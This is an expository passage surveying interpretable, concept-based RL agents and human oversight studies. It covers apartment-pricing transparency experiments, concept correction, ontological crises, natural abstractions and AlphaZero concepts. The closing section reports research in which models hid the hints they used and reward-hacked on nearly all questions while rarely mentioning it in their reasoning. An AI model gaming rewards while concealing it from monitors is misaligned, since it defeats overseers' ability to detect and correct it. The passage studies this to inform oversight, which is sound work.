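The last difficulty is leakage, which Delfosse and colleagues avoided in Pong by computing the features with ordinary code. Suppose a neural network predicts the ball's height from camera images instead, and has learned to estimate it partly from the opponent's paddle, which is easier to see than a flickering ball. The builder prunes the opponent from the agent's features and retrains the agent. The tree now tests only the ball's height, but the agent still follows the opponent because the height estimate depends partly on the opponent's paddle.

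## Whether people oversee legible agents better

The researchers who caught the Pong agent watching the wrong paddle had built the agent and could change the game to test their suspicion. Most overseers will have fewer advantages, so the Pong case doesn't settle how much legible features would help them.

Named features may help people who sense that something is wrong identify the specific error. A short list of sensible features may also reassure people, so that they stop asking what the list leaves out. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas on human participants, but much of the evidence comes from models that predict prices or classify images, not from agents.

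### Catching a transparent model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments with a model's help. Some participants had a model with two features, which calculated the price in dollars as

$$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

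Other participants had a model with eight features that gave nearly the same predictions. About half of each group could see the model's weights, and for the rest the model was a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its estimates no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price estimates.

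The most worrying result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected an unreasonably high price less than people who couldn't. The price was for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and the model had added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The same thing happened in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median. For a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

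Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload caused this result, rather than excessive trust, so it may not support the pessimistic view. People busy with the weights may not have noticed that the apartment was odd. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When 1,000 participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw a model, transparency no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the last experiment, half of 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency hurt the people who didn't see the message and made no significant difference to those who did.

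There is less evidence that transparency made people overconfident. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the transparent two-feature model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than a separate group rated its confidence in the eight-feature black box. The second experiment found no significant difference.

The number of features in the model had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake, even though the two-feature model had no information about bedrooms and the eight-feature model did. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affects people's ability to tell which model is more accurate.

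Transparency did help the researchers. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights how much each bathroom added to the price. Transparency may therefore be more useful for finding a model's weaknesses in advance than for spotting individual errors. The Pong diagnosis also fits this pattern.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases and hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them. A warning system for a confined agent would need information that the agent doesn't receive. A detector that received only the cleaning robot's three features couldn't warn anyone about a vase.

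### How many concepts people can check

To correct an agent's readings, a person has to look at the scene and judge which concepts are really there. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested 125 people on a task much like this, using an image classifier that names scenes, such as "bedroom". For each of ten images, participants marked which concepts were present, saw how the concepts added up to a score for each of four scenes, and guessed which scene the classifier had chosen. A comparison group saw only example images for each scene.

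| What participants saw | Median time per image | Share of present concepts they recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so people learned something about the classifier from the concepts. But the concepts were barely more useful than the example images, and results varied far more between participants than between groups.

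Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of people's stated preferences. 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The limit should probably be lower for people whose job is to correct mistakes. When given 32 concepts, participants missed more than two in five of the ones that were present, and even with eight they missed more than a quarter.

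The limit also depends on the kind of feature. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only concepts that are either present or absent, whereas Ye and colleagues describe Pong with seven numerical concepts. A person can read seven numbers quickly, but rewriting them as yes-or-no statements would produce 1,848 concepts. The 57 yes-or-no features that Decision-Relevant Selection could pick for Pong are closer to what Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, and they are well over the limit.

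### Predicting and editing an agent's policy

A few studies have tested people on policies that choose actions. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (2024), Tambwekar and Gombolay showed 231 people a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a three-level decision tree from a collection of policies that people had specified. Each participant watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next. They then repeated the task with a description of the policy in one of four formats: the tree itself, a paragraph of text, a simplified text, or a program.

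People who saw the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people who saw the plain text, and about 1.3 more than people who saw the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. Text did relatively better among people with little computer science experience.

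None of the four formats had a significant effect on trust. This is only weak evidence against the pessimistic view, because all four were legible and described the same policy. The study didn't compare trust in a legible policy with trust in an opaque one, and participants weren't asked to find a fault.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, let people change a policy as well as read it. Fifty participants each played with a trained agent in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Some could edit the agent's decision tree between rounds, which led to significant improvement over repeated games. Their teams also did better than teams that had a tree but couldn't edit it.

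That supports the optimistic view, since people used their understanding of a policy to get better results. But black-box partners were easier to train and led to better team performance, and a simple hand-written strategy of cooperating outperformed every approach. In one of the game's kitchens, two programmed players scored 408 when they shared ingredients and 306 when each worked alone. The study also measured how well people adapted a partner to their own way of playing, which is different from catching a dangerous mistake.

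Other work claims benefits for human oversight without measuring them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, chose a tree for their Overcooked agent because people can easily inspect and revise it. In their system, however, a language model finds and rewrites the faulty branches. People took part only as the agent's partners in the game, so the higher scores reported in the paper aren't evidence about oversight.

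In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) had 50 people work out which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man and then rate how much they trusted it. The tree's inputs were 16 unnamed numbers from a neural network, so a typical test was whether feature 13 was at most 0.81. A person can follow such a tree perfectly without knowing what feature 13 represents in the game. The questions used a tree cut down to three levels, but the reported scores come from the full tree. The trust ratings therefore apply to a simplified version of the policy, with inputs that nobody could explain to the participants.

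In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people saw a robot's camera view and logical rules extracted from its network, then guessed which of two ways the robot would steer. They did better than chance, though the paper describes the experiment as minimal.

Many claims about interpretable policies rest on stand-ins for human performance:

- **Expert opinion.** *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four Pong policies was the most interpretable, and told them they didn't have to read the policies carefully.
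- **Computing cost.** *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses a policy's running time and memory to estimate how easily a person could work through it.
- **Interpretability scores.** Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify trees step by step and track "interpretability proxies" along with the reward.

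These measures take little effort and are repeatable, and a tree with thousands of branches is certainly hard to read. But the measures can't replace tests on people, as the apartment experiments show. The transparent two-feature model would score well on any measure of simplicity, but it made people worse at correcting a large mistake.

### What happens when someone corrects a concept

Suppose a robot is driving at a box while its obstacle reading is "none". An intervention would go like this:

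1. A person compares the reading with the scene and changes it to "obstacle: ahead".
2. The decision layer picks a new action, using the corrected reading and all the others as they were. The robot should now stop.
3. At the next step, the concept predictor makes a new prediction and may repeat the mistake. The person then has to correct it again, unless the system carries the correction forward.

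The main drawback is that checking an agent's concepts takes so much of a person's attention. Participants in the concept study needed about 17 seconds to check eight concepts, while an Atari agent acts about a dozen times a second. Nobody could check that agent's concept values live, so a person would have to slow the agent down, watch a few critical concepts, or review recordings afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the answers they are supposed to explain, so there may also be many errors to find.

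Correct information can also make a decision worse. Suppose the robot is 6 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. Its network underestimates both numbers by half, giving 3 metres and 1.5 metres per second. The errors cancel out, and the estimated arrival time is still 2 seconds. If a person corrects only the distance, the estimate rises to 4 seconds and the robot may brake too late. Correcting the speed as well would bring the estimate back to 2 seconds.

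Verghese and colleagues studied this kind of failure, which they call partial intervention harm. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, they define the harm as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the model's average loss after the corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is its average loss without any. A positive value means that the corrections made the model worse.

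In their models, the decision layer receives some unlabelled information as well as the named concepts. Correcting a concept leaves the unlabelled information unchanged, which can produce a combination that did not occur in training. If the decision layer has learned to compensate for a concept's usual errors, it will keep compensating after someone corrects the concept. Verghese and colleagues note that a similar mismatch can arise between concepts when a person corrects one but not a related one.

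The first experiment tested models on artificial data with five concepts, correcting the concepts in every possible order. For models without special training, 84% of these orders were harmful. The second experiment used bird classifiers trained on sets of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders. Even correcting all 50 concepts made the classifiers without special training worse, raising their average loss by 0.0198.

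Adding Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term for fully corrected concepts fixed that problem, but 91.2% of the sequences still passed through a stage that was worse than no correction. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty that applied whenever one more correct value increased the loss. This cut the share of harmful sequences to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

These percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase in average loss, however small. Before the penalty, the worst stage raised the loss by an average of 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm from correcting everything in the ordinary classifiers. With the penalty, the average increase was 0.0004. Harm was more common when the concepts left out more of what the task required, which is more troubling for confined agents because a designer's list of concepts is likely to be incomplete.

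No people or agents took part in these tests. A program supplied the true values in a random order, whereas a person would probably start with the reading that looked most wrong, and might correct it wrongly. An agent's mistakes also affect what happens next, so a small error could grow or the agent could recover from it. The Decision-Relevant Selection experiments did simulate corrections with agents, and the corrections had mixed effects.

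### Mistakes with no reading to correct

A person can correct only the features on the list. When the cleaning robot is about to hit the vase, its position, battery and dirt readings may all be accurate, so there would be nothing to correct. An overseer could enter a false battery level to send the robot to its charger, but only if they spotted the vase in time and knew the policy well enough to tell which false reading would work.

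The optimistic and pessimistic views differ most on whether people oversee legible agents better. A list of three features might make it obvious that the robot has no information about vases, or it might hold the overseer's attention on three accurate readings while the robot drives into a vase. Researchers could test this by giving people an agent whose list lacks something important, showing the list to only some of them, and counting how many in each group notice the omission before it causes an accident.

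None of the studies of agents tested whether people would notice a missing feature. They measured prediction, teamwork or stated trust. The apartment experiments come closest to testing this, because the two-feature model had no information about bedrooms, but that model only gave advice about prices.

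## When the designer's vocabulary falls short

A designer picks an agent's features based on the tasks they have in mind and their current understanding of the world, and both can change. The owner of the cleaning robot may buy a vase, or move the robot to a laboratory where a clear liquid on the floor could be water or acid. The agent may also come to rely on distinctions that the designer has no word for.

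Research on confined agents has mostly avoided this problem. Like most work on concept bottlenecks, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) assumes a single bottleneck whose concepts people can easily perceive. It leaves open what should count as a concept in reinforcement learning.

### When the model of the world changes

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model of its environment.

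Designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because builders care about the world outside the agent, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy that it may try to manipulate. The cleaning robot that turns its camera to the wall has a goal defined this way.

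De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. His method assigns each state of the new model probabilities over the states of the old one. The new state's value is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. The method searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. The best translation matches the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent still heads for the right-hand end, as most people would want.

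This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the second square its full value and the middle square half that value, although nobody decided that the middle square was worth anything. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

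An agent with a fixed feature list never has such a crisis, because its features stay the same whatever the world turns out to be like. De Blanc thinks an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. Confinement also leaves the translation problem to the designer, who faces it whenever they revise the list. Suppose the designer replaces "dirt visible" with separate readings for dust, stains and spills. The old rule gave one point for a step without visible dirt, which doesn't determine how much a faint stain should count.

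### Values that depend on people's own concepts

John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the same difficulty is inherent in human values. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. They exist in a person's model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing outside it. For example, someone can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but an AI system can't fulfil that wish because ghosts don't exist.

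People also want these things to be true, not merely to look true. In Wentworth's example, an AI system learns what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person ranks a world low if they notice a mass grave in a news picture, but they miss killings that nobody reported. The system may conclude that the person prefers mass killings to stay out of the news. If people rank the system's actions instead, an action may not fit into their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

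If the system uses the person's model of the world, it may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on. A designer who confines an agent to legible features accepts the risk of bad predictions and keeps the person's concepts, including any flaws in them.

One reader replied to Wentworth that people revise their concepts all the time, and that some of the things they valued turn out not to exist. The reader argued that an AI system should learn how people would want such revisions to go, rather than have a general translation method decide for them. That would be hard to do with a fixed list of features, since the agent would need some representation of the revision itself.

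### Whether learners converge on the same concepts

Wentworth thinks some concepts are less problematic than "ghost". "Tree" describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes this idea. As *Natural Abstraction* states it, most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, the summaries of this information are the concepts people normally use, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

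If this is right, the designer's vocabulary has a good chance of covering what a capable agent needs, and any missing concept should be easy for both the designer and the agent to recognise once someone points it out. Otherwise, a list of features that looks complete to people may fail to separate states the agent would need to tell apart.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the claim for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, such that anyone who knows its value can learn nothing more about one part from the other. Alice can be sure that her variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if she could work it out from either part alone:

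$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Temperature is the standard example. An observer can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from either of two separate chunks, and once it is known, studying one chunk gives no further information about the details of the other.

In the proof, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his variable, since it accounts for everything the two parts share. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$. Conversely, anything that both parts reveal is shared information, which Bob's variable must contain. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

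The second half of the argument applies to the vase. Let $X_1$ be the room at noon and $X_2$ the room a minute later. Either one shows whether there is a vase, so any model that fully explains how the two moments are related must contain that fact in some form. But the theorem doesn't limit how hard that fact might be to extract. The theorem is also about agents that predict the room. A cleaning robot trained by reward can end up without a concept that every good predictor would have.

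The theorem doesn't show that most concepts people care about meet its conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell note that such a variable doesn't always exist. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review, gave formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results but also criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment.

### Evidence from people and networks

Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. In the 2022 study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could read many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. This is better evidence that a learner can form human concepts on its own than similar findings about language models, which learn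 from human-written text and could be copying the concepts in it.

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that language models trained on different languages converge on shared structure. It suggests that people do the same because their environments have much in common. For example, many cultures have similar families, so they may arrive at similar concepts of a parent.

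A reader of Wentworth's original project post, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, objected that different languages, cultures and even academic fields come up with different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. An AI system is likely to differ from people far more than people differ from one another.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. To test this, researchers give two networks the same items, for example as pictures to one and captions to the other, and check whether the networks represent them similarly.

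*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two flaws in these comparisons. Many measures give unrelated networks a positive score that rises with the number of values each network uses to represent an item, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both flaws by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then repeating the whole procedure to see what scores chance alone would produce.

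After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were. Chance explains little of the agreement, because if each network picks an item's 10 nearest neighbours from 1,000 others, unrelated networks will agree on about 1% of them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued in reply that this comparison had changed two things at once. The local measure depended on which items are related, while the global ones also depended on numerical quantities such as distances. The paper introduced a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each network, it links all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then checks which links the two networks' trees share. Agreement on the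 links survived the same correction and generally rose with the models' capacity. When the lengths also had to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened, both for near neighbours and for the tree.

The two studies differ on how far convergence extends, but both find that networks are much more alike in which things they represent as related than in the distances between them. This suggests that categories will carry over from one model to another better than distance thresholds. For example, two networks may both place a glass bowl next to a vase, but a rule that treats everything within a fixed distance of "vase" as fragile may protect the bowl in only one of them. This is an extrapolation, because the studies compared models of images, video and text with each other, not agents with people.

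*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two proposed reasons why networks may converge on similar representations. Training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations work for a network that has to handle more tasks. According to the paper, the extent of convergence is unclear. If the second cause is important, an agent trained on one narrow task is the least likely to share its designer's concepts.

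### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its network may contain both familiar concepts and useful ones that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for the unfamiliar ones and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it chose with worse lines from the same tree. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity along which the chosen line scored higher than the worse lines at every step, and treated each one as a candidate concept. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

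Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed the next two tests. In the first, an earlier version of AlphaZero had to lack the concept and then learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the second, the concept had to be easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than in terms of human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

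| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal article prints the last result as 7 of 15, but 16 fits the percentages in the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.)

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight gains, three ties and two losses gives a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The improvement is probably real but much less certain than reported.

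Schut and colleagues also had no comparison group that studied other strong moves. They acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger ideas, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely search for non-obvious moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

The concepts were very hard to name. In one position, most players would attack the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues could come no closer to describing this than "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any such label oversimplifies. Another concept combined improving one's own pieces with provoking weaknesses in the opponent's position, and in one line it led to a queen sacrifice for long-term gain.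 The player who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

One of the failures involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. According to the preprint, AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. It also has no reason to finish a game quickly.

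A designer who wrote a feature list for a chess agent would include material and the safety of the king. They could not have included AlphaZero's concepts, because nobody knew of them. Once a concept was discovered, the designer could add it as a computed feature, but its name would describe it only roughly, and an overseer would have to learn its meaning from examples. The grandmasters found that difficult when they were learning to choose good moves, and nobody tested whether they could tell when AlphaZero was applying a concept wrongly.

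### Letting unnamed information through

When the list of concepts is too short, a designer can let the agent also use unnamed information. Zabounidis and colleagues did this in their game of tag, in which a team of robots defends a goal against attackers. One version of the defenders' policy used five kinds of concept: whether an attacker was in range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, and the attackers' relative orientation and position. Another version used only the first three, plus a residual channel of 23 unlabelled numbers that the network could use for anything.

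The table shows how often the defenders won with two robots on each side. For the last column, a program corrected every wrong concept value. The real robots used the policies trained in simulation, and the results come from only 20 games each.

| Policy | Simulation | Real robots | Real robots, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five concepts | 83% | 25% | 95% |
| Three concepts | 23% | not reported | not reported |
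| Three concepts and residual | 51% | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% | 35% | not applicable |

In simulation, the residual channel made up for about half of the loss from the missing concepts, although the result varied widely between training runs. The channel's drawback appeared on the real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones. Corrections rescued the policy with the full list of concepts but didn't help the one with the residual channel, because an overseer can't correct a number without knowing what it represents.

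The residual may be only part of the problem. When Zabounidis and colleagues corrected only the same three concepts in the policy that had all five, it won 20% of its real games, fewer than it won with no corrections. The readings that needed correcting were position and orientation, which the other policy did not have as concepts. Without corrections, the policy with no concepts did best on real robots because it had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever the attackers did.

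Zabounidis and colleagues trained the residual to be uncorrelated with the named concepts so that it would not duplicate them, and *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops a variant with the same aim. This reduces duplication, but uncorrelated quantities can still be related. If $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $x$ completely determines $x^2$.

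Policies that mix rules with neural networks make a similar trade-off in a different place. In GRAIL the image can bypass the rules, and in NEXUS a network carries out the skills that the rules select, so the rules don't fully account for the agent's behaviour in either system. Leaving skills to a network may be acceptable if mistakes within a skill do little harm, but it is a poor choice for a robot whose "drive to the charger" skill could break a vase.

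Designers can also ask a language model for a longer list of features, as in ConceptTree, so that every feature still has a name. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that image classifiers with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which implies that the lists leave out something useful. The approach also requires concepts that people can express in words and a model that can recognise them, which is a problem in specialised fields. It would not have produced AlphaZero's concepts. Few people will read a list of hundreds of features.

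### Agents that keep their state in words

Many agents now consist of a language model that reads instructions, writes out its reasoning, acts and keeps notes for later. The notes resemble a list of legible features, except that their vocabulary isn't fixed. A cleaning robot run this way could write "there is a vase by the door today, go around it" even if its designer never thought of vases.

Omission therefore matters less, because nobody has to foresee the vase. The model still has to detect the vase and record it, but its training text includes a lot about vases and about people who were upset when one broke. If the owner buys something new, the robot can describe it in existing words. It can also qualify its description ("probably glass"), which a yes-or-no feature doesn't allow.

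The drawback is that the words are less firmly tied to what they describe, because nobody labels an agent's notes as people label the concepts in a bottleneck. The written reasoning also isn't the only route from input to answer, since the model still has the original input and does much of its computation internally without writing it down. The text can therefore be accurate and sensible and still have little to do with why the model acted.

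Notes can come closer to a real bottleneck. If an agent starts each session with only its notes from the last one, anything it carries over has to be in them. A person can read the notes, correct a line and see whether the agent behaves differently. Within a session, though, the agent can carry information forward without writing it in the notes.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a layer of named concepts, which people can read and adjust, to the language model itself. Their models classified text about as accurately as ordinary ones. Writing text needs far more information than any concept list holds, so for that task the researchers placed an unlabelled layer beside the concepts and trained it to contain as little information about them as possible. This is the same compromise as the residual channel in the game of tag, so someone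 who reads the concepts sees only part of what shapes the text.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that affected its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark pointing to one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

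They also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time, so an overseer who relied on that text would have missed nearly all of the reward hacking.

These models are well behind those of late 2026, and the percentages may not carry over. The test also covers an unfavourable case, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out and so has little need to write about it. When a model can't do a task without writing down many steps, the text has to contain more of the computation. Hints are useful because researchers know exactly what changed the answer, which they seldom do when an agent is working on a real task.

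Written reasoning can also be accurate and still not help. In Çağatan and Zhao's racing grid, GPT-5-mini described its own looping but kept looping. Someone reading the text could have seen the problem but would still have had to step in to stop it.
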